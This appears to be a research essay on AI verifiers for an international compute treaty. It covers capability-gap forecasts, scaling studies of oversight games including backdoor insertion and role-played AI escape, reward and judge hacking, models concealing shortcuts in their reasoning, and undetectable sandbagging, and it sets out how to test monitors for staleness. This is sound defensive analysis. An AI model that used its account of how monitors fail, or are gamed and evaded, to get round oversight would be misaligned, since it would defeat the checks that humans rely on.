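- On the ECI, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points.
- On AISI's cyber tests, the lag in mid-2026 was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as The Decoder reported.
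- On a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity benchmarks, the lag in October 2026 was six to seven months, as Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The cyber figures probably deserve more weight here than the general ones, because a verifier spends much of its time reading code that someone may have written to mislead it. Open-weight models seem to have caught up somewhat on AISI's tests but slipped slightly on the ECI, so the parties shouldn't count on the lag disappearing.

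Politics could make the lag longer. The best open-weight model is Chinese, and Washington might refuse to rely on it even after a full inspection. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. If neither China nor the United States accepted the other's models, they could use one from a third country, but those models are much weaker. Mistral Medium 3.5, from France, scored 142.5 on the ECI when it came out in April 2026, a level that OpenAI's o1 had reached 16 months earlier.

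In a fairly ordinary case, the verifier enters service 17 points behind the frontier, which is more than a year's progress. Using an open-weight model accounts for 8 of those points, two months of private use by developers for 2, and a six-month approval lag for 7. A faster examination would help as much as a shorter update interval.

Good tools could recover part of the loss. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, compares bare models with models given software tools for planning and carrying out tasks. On a software-repair benchmark, the best of these tools raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. The strongest new models, used bare, often failed to match the previous generation with good tools. So a verifier with carefully built tools may perform like a newer model. But the systems it monitors have tools too, and their developers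 can keep improving those tools.

### Will the rate hold?

The forecast assumes that the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year. A similar assumption would have been badly wrong for a treaty signed in June 2024. Suppose the states had frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model, and expected the best score to rise by 6 points a year, the rate that Epoch now fits to the models of that period. They would have planned for a gap of 3 points after six months, 6 after a year and 12 after two years. The actual gaps were about 13, 18 and 32. Reasoning models arrived three months after the hypothetical signing, and within six months the gap was already larger than the one planned for two years.

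The date of the change is hard to determine, even with hindsight. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed the acceleration in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model, and found that progress had almost doubled in speed. In METR's data, the same analysis found an acceleration of only 40%, starting in October 2024. States waiting for clear evidence of a new trend would have waited for much of an update interval.

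Progress also comes in jumps. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model that Epoch listed through mid-August beat it. By November the record had risen more than 11 points. A schedule based on the average rate can be right over two years and still leave the verifier badly outmatched for months.

The reason to expect faster growth is that AI is doing more of the work of AI research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so these agents are already part of ordinary work.

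Doubling the success rate in seven months doesn't mean that research goes twice as fast. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly, people would still need as long as before for the other 54%, so research would go at most about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). If the index sped up in proportion, it would rise by 26 points a year. The real effect should be smaller, since OpenAI's figure covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over to agents, and experiments still have to wait for chips.

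Anthropic's AI needed 11 days for the Fermat proof announced in September. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company says its new models formalised the proof in 30 hours. That is almost nine times faster, though Anthropic may have used more machines or drawn on the earlier proof.

There are also good reasons to expect slower growth. Current agents are weakest at judgement, the part of research that is hardest to delegate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. In an earlier round, models did best at coding and data analysis and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. If good judgement limits AI research, more agents may run many more experiments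 without making much more progress.

The gain from reasoning models may also have been a one-off. These models came with a new emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and being rewarded for success. Developers could initially expand this training from a small base, but as it takes up more of their computing power, further expansion requires more chips, electricity and money.

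A treaty would also slow progress, if it worked. The rate of 14 points a year comes from a period when nobody limited training runs. Under the example treaty's cap on computing power, compliant developers would have to rely mainly on better algorithms, so the earlier rate would overstate the verifier's gap to their systems. But the verifier is meant to catch developers who break the cap, and their systems might keep improving at the old rate.

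Plausible estimates of the gap therefore vary widely. If a verifier starts level with the best system, the gap after two years would be 12 points at the old rate of 6 points a year, 28 at the current rate of 14, and 52 at a rate of 26. After six months, the gap would be 3, 7 or 13 points, so the parties can tolerate a much larger error in forecasting the rate if they update the verifier often.

The states should be suspicious of a slowdown that appears only in the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Even a much better model can hardly improve on these results. Unless testers keep adding harder tasks, an index can level off while the systems continue to improve, and the states might lengthen the update interval when they should shorten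 it.

### What a general index misses

Verifying a treaty depends on how well one system can hide a violation and how well another can find it. The ECI measures neither, and a single overall score can hide large differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra led the index with a score of 166 when it came out, but Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 170 on mathematics and only 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1, which was behind it overall, scored 167 on software engineering. The 6-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of average progress. Fable 5.1 would be harder to monitor for a verifier that reads training code, even though Astra ranked first overall.

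Particular skills can also improve much faster than the index. Mantell and Stewart describe tests with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that requires planning far ahead. In the spring of 2026, even the best models could barely finish the game. By October, they won more than nine in ten runs at the basic difficulty, though the top ECI score had risen by only about 7 points since April. Models might get better at concealment just as abruptly, especially since they have recently become much better at reasoning without written steps.

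Benchmarks also don't measure how a model performs against an adversary. They mostly consist of tasks with known answers, and nobody changes a task after studying how the model works. A state that wants to hide a training run can choose which records to falsify and prepare them for months, while the verifier has to judge the file it receives with a computing budget that the parties fixed in advance. That budget matters more with newer models, which AISI found gain disproportionately from being allowed more tokens. AISI also found that their results on its simulated network attacks would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens. If the state can use as much compute as it wants, its model may perform much better than a verifier with the same index score.

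The index may also exaggerate the verifier's problem, since being better at mathematics doesn't obviously help a system forge a chip log. The ECI gap is therefore a reason to suspect that the detection rate has fallen, but its size can't be used to estimate the drop.

Oversight experiments often measure the gap in Elo points instead. There appears to be no published conversion from the ECI or time horizons to Elo ratings, so the 14 ECI points a year can't replace the Elo points in the earlier example, where a verifier falls from a 100-point to a 300-point disadvantage.

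Researchers could estimate how many Elo points each ECI point is worth by having several models with known ECI scores play a game in which one side hides violations and the other looks for them, then plotting the resulting Elo ratings against the index. Suppose each index point were worth 15 Elo points. A year's progress would then create a gap of 210 Elo points, and the hiding side would win 77% of contests if the two sides had started level. If each index point were worth half as much, the hiding side would win 65%. The researchers would need to fit a separate line for each role, since a model might improve faster at hiding than at finding, and repeat the work as new models moved beyond the tested range.

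## How a growing gap turns into missed violations

A capability gap matters to a treaty only if it causes the verifier to miss more violations. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure that link. It treated oversight as a game between two AI players, tested how well models of different ability played each side, and fitted curves to the results. None of the overseers was frozen, but a small change to the paper's formula covers that case.

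### Oversight as a game

The overseen system, which Engels and colleagues call Houdini, tries to get something past an overseer called the Guard. One of them wins each game. Every model plays both roles against the others, and the results give it two Elo ratings, one as Houdini and one as Guard. The ratings are the ones that best predict the observed wins under the standard chess formula:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

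Here *p* is the Guard's chance of winning, *H* is Houdini's rating and *G* is the Guard's. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard 200 points ahead wins 76% of the time, and one 200 points behind wins 24%. The numbers 10 and 400 are conventions from chess.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They expected skill at a task to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, more ability doesn't help, just as the average toddler loses every game of chess. Above it, skill rises in a straight line. Eventually a player has nothing left to learn, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. If *g* is general ability, skill *E* is

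- *E*₁ when *g* is at or below *g*₁
- *E*₁ + *m*(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E*₂ when *g* is at or above *g*₂

The slope *m* is how many points of task skill a model gains for each point of general ability. A model that gains 100 points in general ability gains 200 at the task if *m* is 2, and none if *m* is 0.

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a simple counting game, in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total and the first to reach 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it. The models' ratings showed both plateaus with a slope between them, though the curve fitted the weaker models less well. For the oversight games, the researchers used a statistical test to decide whether the data justified a plateau or only a straight line.

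### Four games

The study used 14 models, from Llama 3.2 3B (Arena rating 1,103) to a version of GPT-4o (1,377). Most of the games took place between February and April 2025.

In *Mafia*, a party game, five villagers are the Guards and one secret Mafia member is Houdini. The Mafia member eliminates a player each night, and the survivors talk and vote someone out each day. Players in both roles improved as their general ability increased, but the villagers improved faster.

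In *Debate*, two models defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source text picks the winner. The debaters count as Houdinis and the judge as the Guard. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters barely changed. Results were similar on two other question sets. On a fourth, BoolQ, performance in both roles changed little with capability.

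*Backdoor Code* is the game closest to a verifier's work. Houdini receives a working program and adds a hidden fault. It wins if the program still passes its original tests, fails on an input Houdini chose, and gets past the Guard, which reads the code five times and takes a majority vote. Houdini has up to five attempts to produce a fault that works. Even the strongest Houdinis hardly exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards, but their ratings rose steeply with general ability, while the Guards' ratings barely rose.

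*Wargames* is a role-playing exercise set at a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI that tries to gain trust and escape, and another plays its monitor. Each submits a list of actions for each of five simulated months. A third model narrates what happens and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. Each pair played 50 games. More capable models were better monitors but barely better at escaping, perhaps because models of all abilities tried much the same strategies.

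| Game | Overseen side, as models improve | Overseer, as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Gets better | Gets better faster |
| Debate | Stays about the same | Gets better |
| Backdoor Code | Gets much better | Barely changes |
| Wargames | Stays about the same | Gets better |

These are simplified tests. The models deceived because they were prompted to, and nobody trained them to do it well. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human reader, and real attacks can involve several files. Playing the part of an escaping AI in a story is very different from trying to escape. All the models are much less capable than those a verifier would have to monitor today, so the flat lines for Debate and Wargames may not continue.

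### Freezing the overseer

Engels and colleagues use their curves to study chains of overseers, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. With a frozen verifier, only the overseen side's rating changes. If that side starts *d* points ahead of the verifier at the task and gains *r* points a year, the detection rate after *t* years is

*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*d* + *rt*)/400))

This extension is not in the paper, and no experiment has tested it on a treaty verifier. The extension treats the Guard's chance of winning as the detection rate and assumes that the overseen side improves steadily. In the table below, the verifier starts with a 200-point advantage, so *d* is −200. The values of *d* and *r* are illustrative.

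| Yearly rise in the overseen side's skill | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 100 points | 76% | 70% | 64% | 50% |
| 200 points | 76% | 64% | 50% | 24% |
| 400 points | 76% | 50% | 24% | 3% |

If the facility receives 20 real violations a month and the monitored systems gain 200 points a year, the verifier catches about 15 of them at first, 10 after a year and 5 after two years.

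If the gap grows by 200 points a year, the ratio of caught to missed violations halves about every seven months. A verifier that starts by catching 95% of violations would catch 86% after one year and 66% after two. Because the decline can speed up like this, a good result after one year wouldn't justify skipping the next update.

The yearly rise *r* equals the overseen side's slope *m* multiplied by the yearly gain in general ability. The verifier's slope does not affect *r*, because a frozen verifier gains no ability. As a result, a task on which oversight gets easier when both sides improve can get steadily harder for a frozen overseer. Suppose general ability rises by 200 points a year, and the slopes in Mafia are 1.5 for the villagers and 1 for the Mafia member. (These slopes are invented, but the villagers' slope was steeper in the experiment.) If both sides keep using the latest models,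 the villagers gain 300 points a year and the Mafia member gains 200, so the villagers pull ahead by 100 points a year. If the villagers are frozen while the Mafia member keeps improving, they fall behind by 200 points a year.

Freezing the overseer does much less harm in Debate and Wargames, where the overseen side's slope was near zero. The old overseer would perform about as well as before, and the parties would lose only the improvement a newer one could have brought. That loss depends on how the overseer receives its evidence. In one coding test in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge with 122 billion parameters scored 0.11 to 0.14 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one with 35 billion when the judges were given only one side. When they were given both sides, the scores differed by no more than 0.005.

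So before freezing a verifier, the parties should measure, for each of its tasks, how much better stronger models are at the violator's side. Nobody seems to have done this for treaty checks. The plateaus complicate the measurement. If current models are still too weak to conceal a certain violation, the verifier may catch every attempt for a year, then start missing them once models pass the threshold. If models have already reached the upper plateau, further progress shouldn't reduce detection.

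The formula also has to be adjusted for guessing and false alarms. A Debate judge that picks at random is right half the time, so its success rate should level off near 50%, but the formula lets it fall to zero. Similarly, if a treaty verifier can no longer tell violations from compliant files and flags 5% of compliant files, it should also catch about 5% of violations by luck. In Backdoor Code, a Guard could win every game by flagging every program, so its win rate is a fair measure of detection only if the parties hold the false alarm rate steady.

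### Do stronger systems hide violations better?

The slope in Backdoor Code is steep mainly because more of the stronger models' backdoors worked. When Engels and colleagues looked only at working backdoors, the Guards missed about the same share whether a strong or a weak model had written them. The slope is therefore less alarming than it looks for a verifier that has to read training code.

Suppose a weak model tries to plant 100 backdoors and 40 of them work. The Guard catches half of those and misses the other 20. A stronger model gets 90 to work in 100 attempts, and the Guard again catches half, missing 45. The Guard's win rate falls from 80% to 55%, because it also wins whenever Houdini fails to produce a working backdoor. Its detection rate on working backdoors is 50% in both cases, so a test with planted violations would show no decline even though more than twice as many violations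 get through. This effect reaches its limit when all 100 attempts work. After that, more backdoors would get through only if models also learned to hide them better.

There is evidence that more capable models can be better at hiding violations. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks with flawed scoring, so that the models learned to collect rewards through shortcuts. Other models then read their chains of thought and tried to identify the cheating. On mathematics problems, the researchers compared monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on eight trained models. Larger monitors did better in every case, though the largest was not much better than the 14-billion one. Stronger models were harder to catch because their written reasoning was of higher quality even when it masked a shortcut. Detection became harder even though the trained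 models were still much smaller than the largest monitors.

This conflicts with the result from Backdoor Code, but Engels and colleagues asked models to hide a fault, while Wang, Joshi and colleagues used training that rewarded shortcuts. A state that wanted to cheat could use training too, so its systems might improve at concealment faster than Backdoor Code suggests. For checks that rely on reading a model's reasoning, the parties should probably assume that *r* is well above zero.

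Larger models are not always harder to oversee, however. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used a lie detector during training to pick out answers for closer review. Undetected deception fell from 34% for models with 1 billion parameters to 14% for models with 405 billion. But these figures assume a detector that catches 99% of lies at every size, so they don't show how an old detector would perform on a new model. False alarms could also rise to impractical levels when the training material differed from what the detector had learned on. A frozen verifier could likewise raise false alarms on unfamiliar but compliant work, though the inspectors would at least notice the extra referrals.

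### Misses that a better model may not fix

Some of the misses in the verifier's record may have little to do with the capability gap. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on a simple privacy check. An assistant gave a customer personal information, and the model, acting as the monitor, had to decide whether it came from someone else's record. In the easiest cases, the leaked information was plainly the wrong kind, such as a blood group when the customer had asked for a delivery address.

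Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of compliant cases that the monitor passes. The verifier in the earlier example, which detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant files, would score (80 + 95) ÷ 2 = 87.5%. The best possible score depends on how different violations look from compliant cases:

best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × *TV*

*TV*, or total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of case look exactly alike and 1 if they never look alike. When *TV* is 0, no monitor, however capable, can do better than guessing at random.

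In the easiest cases *TV* was 1, and a 20-line program scored 100%. The nine models averaged 60.9%, and each fell 30 to 49 points short of the possible score. Xu found no link between the shortfall and the models' general capability, but a test of nine models could only have revealed a strong link. Adding one sentence that told the monitor to check whether the information was of the right kind raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of their shortfall. The remaining 16.2 points are unexplained and may still reflect a lack of capability.

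This result gives the parties a reason to improve the verifier's instructions before they freeze them. A verifier that misses violations because its instructions are vague will miss them from the first day, and a stronger model with the same instructions might miss many too. But detailed instructions can make a verifier miss violations outside what they specify. In another of Xu's tests, monitors that compared only one specified part of two responses caught 99.7% of leaks in that part and 1.4% of leaks elsewhere. When they had to compare everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of compliant cases.

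Updating the verifier can't raise its accuracy above the limit set by the evidence. If monitored systems leave less readable evidence, violations and compliant work look more alike, and that limit falls. For example, if *TV* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the best possible balanced accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, even for the most capable verifier. To raise the limit, the parties would have to collect better evidence. When Xu gave the monitors a second, actual run of the same request under changed conditions, together with a rule for comparing the two runs, they averaged 90%. With the second run but no rule, they averaged 65.8%. When they had the rule but only imagined the second run, they scored 50.4%, no better than chance. For a treaty, rerunning a system might therefore recover more of the lost detection than having a newer model read the same transcript.

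### Adapting to a fixed target

A frozen verifier can also become less reliable even when the systems it monitors are not improving. Developers see which files it refers to inspectors and which it passes. Even an honest developer may keep the reporting habits that lead to fewer referrals and drop the others. Over time, this favours reporting that the verifier judges too leniently. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator, as happens here, from cases in which the evaluator changes too.

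Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this effect. They worked with reward models, which score the answers of a language model during training. One large reward model supplied the true score. Smaller ones learned to imitate it, and the experiment then optimised a language model to please the imitators. The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the imitators' scores kept rising. When the language model produced many answers and kept the one that scored best, the true gain followed

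*R* = *s*(*α* − *βs*)

Here *s* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from their starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure. The coefficient *α* sets the early gain, and *β* sets how quickly the judge's flaws offset that gain. The true score peaks at *s* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at *s* = *α*/*β*. Between those two points, the answers get worse as the judge's score rises.

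Larger judges had a smaller *β*, so they withstood more optimisation. The size of the language model made little difference, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same point. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites other experiments in which more capable models widened the gap between the judge's score and the true one. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the judge deliberately, and that the pattern may not hold for models that can.

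Developers could replace the judge during training, using fresh feedback each time. By one calculation, if *k* judges each cover an equal share of the optimisation, the final true score rises by an amount proportional to log *k*, so going from one judge to two helps as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that every new judge is as good as the one before, and it probably fails for very frequent replacement. If it holds roughly for a verifier, the first few updates would be the most valuable. The new versions should also learn from recent files, since a larger model trained on the old ones might share its predecessor's weaknesses.

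The parties could delay the problem by training the verifier on more examples before freezing it, but probably not for long. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the true gain grows roughly with the square root of either the amount of optimisation or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the judge, whichever is smaller. Once the amount of optimisation exceeds that logarithm, more optimisation brings no further real improvement. Increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise the limit on the gain by only about 11%.

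*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested frozen language models as judges of solutions to school mathematics problems. The judges had no answer key and output only a score. One small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was trained for 150 steps to get high scores from judges of various sizes.

| Judge | Answers that the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
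|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The small model did not become better at mathematics, and all three judges were larger than it was. A verifier's lead over the systems it monitors therefore doesn't protect it from adaptation. The judge's own accuracy seemed to matter instead. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up accepting fewer wrong ones. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model started accepting many more wrong answers 3.5 times sooner than the other judge. If the gap determined how soon this happened, it should have happened later. But Wang had only 12 pairings of judge and model, too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's accuracy,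 and the judge was weaker than the model in almost none of them. Size was also an unreliable guide. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of initially rejected wrong answers that later got through ranged from 37% to 85%, depending on the model family.

A stronger verifier may hold up much better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a verifier that marked each answer against a checklist. A panel of three frontier models then reviewed the marks. With a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, the share of newly awarded marks that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak verifier's medical results were similar whether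 the trained model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, which supports Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the optimising model matters little.

Even with the stronger verifier, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's, because the checklist left out important faults. A more capable treaty verifier would have the same problem if its rules were incomplete. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), an outdated set of rules for allowing or blocking actions that lacked a single rule gave the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 possible situations.

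The parties should therefore test how quickly a candidate verifier deteriorates under pressure, as well as its initial accuracy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that a judge's rate of decline may affect training results more than its absolute accuracy does.

In the frozen-verifier formula, adaptation would make *r* larger. If growing capability added 100 points a year to the overseen side's skill and adaptation added another 100, a verifier that started at 76% would fall to 50% in one year instead of two. But adaptation depends on how much developers can learn about the verifier, so it doesn't proceed at a fixed yearly rate. The example facility issues 1,000 verdicts a month, but a developer with a copy of the weights could run as many private tests as its budget allowed. Two verifiers of the same age might therefore have very different detection rates if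 developers had learned far more about how one of them judges.

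## Testing whether the verifier has gone stale, and why

Planted violations can show how far a verifier's detection rate has fallen, but the parties also need to know why it fell before they pay for an update. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that monitoring can fail. Either the record lacks the relevant information, or the information is there but the monitor can't understand it. A newer model can fix only the second problem.

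### Running the test

In the example facility, the two states could test the verifier as follows.

1. They agree on a list of violations, such as a hidden training run or a banned use of an approved model. Each state then uses the newest AI systems it can get to produce case files that contain these violations, along with compliant files about similar work.
2. The verifier gives every file a suspicion score, as it would in an ordinary month.
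3. The testers find the threshold at which the verifier flags 5% of the compliant files, and count how many planted violations score above it.
4. A current, stronger monitor scores the same files with the same instructions and tools, again at a false alarm rate of 5%.
5. If the stronger monitor catches many violations that the verifier missed, the verifier has lost understanding and an update can help. If the stronger monitor misses them too, the evidence is probably missing, and the states have to change what goes into the file.

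The newest systems matter because violations made with older ones only show how well the verifier handles systems of that period. If the states can use only public models, the real detection rate is probably somewhat lower than the measured one, since developers have better models in-house. A developer could supply an unreleased model for the test, but might have it hide its violations badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concedes that the company probably could not reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming.

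The stronger monitor doesn't have to be trusted the way the verifier does. It reads only test files, which contain no real secrets, so each state can use its best closed model without showing anyone the weights. To prevent cheating, each state could use its monitor to score files the other state made, and submit the scores before seeing the answers.

A success in step 4 proves that the evidence was in the file, but a failure doesn't prove that it was missing, because an even stronger monitor might have found it. The testers can then give the missed files to human experts who know the answers. If the experts can't point to any trace of the violation, the evidence is very likely missing.

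The experts would also catch faults in the test itself. OpenAI reviewed the misses in one of its own tests and found that most came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for instance over which file operation had needed the user's consent. Evidence can also be missing for mundane reasons. AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyberattacks because the service AISI used did not supply them consistently. The states should check that the files are complete before they attribute a miss to the verifier.

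### A worked example

Suppose that when the states accepted the verifier, it caught 400 of 500 planted violations with a false alarm rate of 5%. A year later, the states plant 200 new violations and make 800 compliant files. They use half of the compliant files to choose a threshold and the other half to check it.

At the frozen threshold of 70, the verifier catches 132 of the 200 violations, or 66%. But it also flags 30 of the 400 compliant files in the second half, or 7.5%, perhaps because the new systems' work looks unfamiliar. At a threshold of 74, it flags 20 compliant files, or 5%, and catches 120 violations. So at an equal false alarm rate, detection has fallen from 80% to 60%.

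To see how far chance could explain the drop, the testers can calculate a 95% Wilson interval, which OpenAI also uses in some of its monitoring tests:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of violations caught, *n* is the number planted, and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from 76% to 83% for the original test and from 53% to 67% for the new one. The two intervals don't overlap, so the decline is almost certainly real. With only 20 planted violations, catching 12 would give an interval from 39% to 78%, so there might have been hardly any decline. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many planted violations.

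These intervals assume the files are independent. If the states wrote 40 scenarios and made five versions of each, the verifier might catch all five or miss all five. In the worst case, the 200 files would carry only as much information as 40, and the interval would widen to 45–74%. New scenarios therefore add more information than new versions of old ones.

The stronger monitor now reads the same *n* = 200 violations. If it catches *b* that the verifier misses, and the verifier catches *c* that it misses, its catch rate exceeds the verifier's by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a 95% interval of ±1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. The table shows three possible results.

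| Caught by the stronger monitor | Only the stronger monitor catches | Only the verifier catches | Gain, with 95% interval | Likely cause of the verifier's misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 (85%) | 56 | 6 | 25 points (18 to 32) | Mostly lost understanding |
| 146 (73%) | 34 | 8 | 13 points (7 to 19) | Some of each |
| 126 (63%) | 14 | 8 | 3 points (−2 to 8) | Mostly missing evidence |

The middle result is probably the most common in practice, and the states can learn more from it by also testing the stronger monitor on the original 500 violations. If it catches 90% of those, its rate has fallen by 17 points, to 73%, while the verifier's has fallen by 20. Most of the verifier's decline would then come from the new systems being harder for any current monitor to read. Updating the verifier would still raise its rate by 13 points, but it would have raised it by 10 on the original violations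 too.

### The same comparison with real monitors

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (CoT stands for chain of thought) includes a similar comparison of two real models, GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-6 Astra, which served as monitors at a false alarm rate of 1.5%.

| What the monitor had to detect | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work | 18% | 73% |
| Harmful side tasks, from actions alone | 56% | 54% |
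| Harmful side tasks, from actions and chain of thought | 99% | 99% |

On deliberately poor work, the older model mostly missed evidence that was there, so replacing the monitor would help a great deal. On side tasks, the newer model was no better when it saw only actions, since a 2-point difference is well within chance in a test of 263 cases. Adding the chain of thought raised both models to 99%. A state that replaced its monitor because of the 56% result would have paid for an update that brought no improvement.

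Both models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor with more computing time might do better. The two runs also used different prompts and settings, but the contrast between the first two rows is too large for those differences to explain easily.

### Monitorability and its measure

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a given property of a system's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It depends on both the system that leaves the evidence and the monitor that reads it. Their example is a system that explains itself honestly in French to a monitor that doesn't know French, and so can't use the information even though all of it is there.

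Their measure, which they call g-mean², multiplies two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the detection rate, and the true negative rate is the share of compliant cases that the monitor passes. At acceptance, the example verifier scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A year later it scores 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. A monitor that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

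Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If 20 of 1,000 files contain a violation, a verifier that flags nothing is right 98% of the time. Accuracy also changes when violations become rarer, even if the verifier hasn't changed. The product of the two rates doesn't depend on how common violations are, so researchers can use it to compare systems that misbehave more or less often.

However, the product can obscure an increase in false alarms. Lowering the example verifier's threshold from 70 to 50 triples its false alarms, but its score hardly changes, at 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. For a treaty, it is better to set the false alarm rate first and then compare detection at that rate. Guan and colleagues mention that research on monitoring often does this, but they leave it for future work.

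Their tests come in three types:

- Some change one thing in the system's situation and ask the monitor whether it influenced the result. For instance, the testers add a hint to a multiple-choice question.
- Others use problems that have only a few known solutions, and ask the monitor which one the system used.
- The rest check a property of the result that testers can establish independently, such as cheating on a coding task. Planted violations belong here.

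Tests with hints need an extra calculation, because the system might have chosen the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose it picks that answer 85% of the time with the hint and 25% without it. At least 60 of those 85 points must come from the hint, so a good monitor should report the hint's influence in at least 71% of the cases where the system picks the hinted answer (60 ÷ 85). Treaty inspectors could use the same method to test whether a verifier detects that an undeclared instruction has changed an AI agent's behaviour.

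When the effect is small, random variation can look like a decline. In one of OpenAI's training runs, monitorability on a test of deliberate underperformance seemed to drop. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had almost stopped underperforming, so the monitor was marked down for missing behavior that was mostly absent. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a case counts and the other 40% to measure it. The states should split their compliant files for the same reason, since a threshold will look better on the files the testers used to choose it.

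### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card includes AISI's measurements of two abilities that could weaken a monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling the reasoning that is written. Testers measure the second by giving the model instructions about that reasoning, such as to write only in lower case.

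| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Samples that followed an instruction about the reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16% | 61% |

The minutes are time horizons at a 50% success rate. Astra's figure is almost nine times Sol's, but AISI warns that it may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI had limited time for its tests, which measured what Astra could do and didn't check whether it actually escapes monitors. The control also weakened considerably when Astra reasoned longer.

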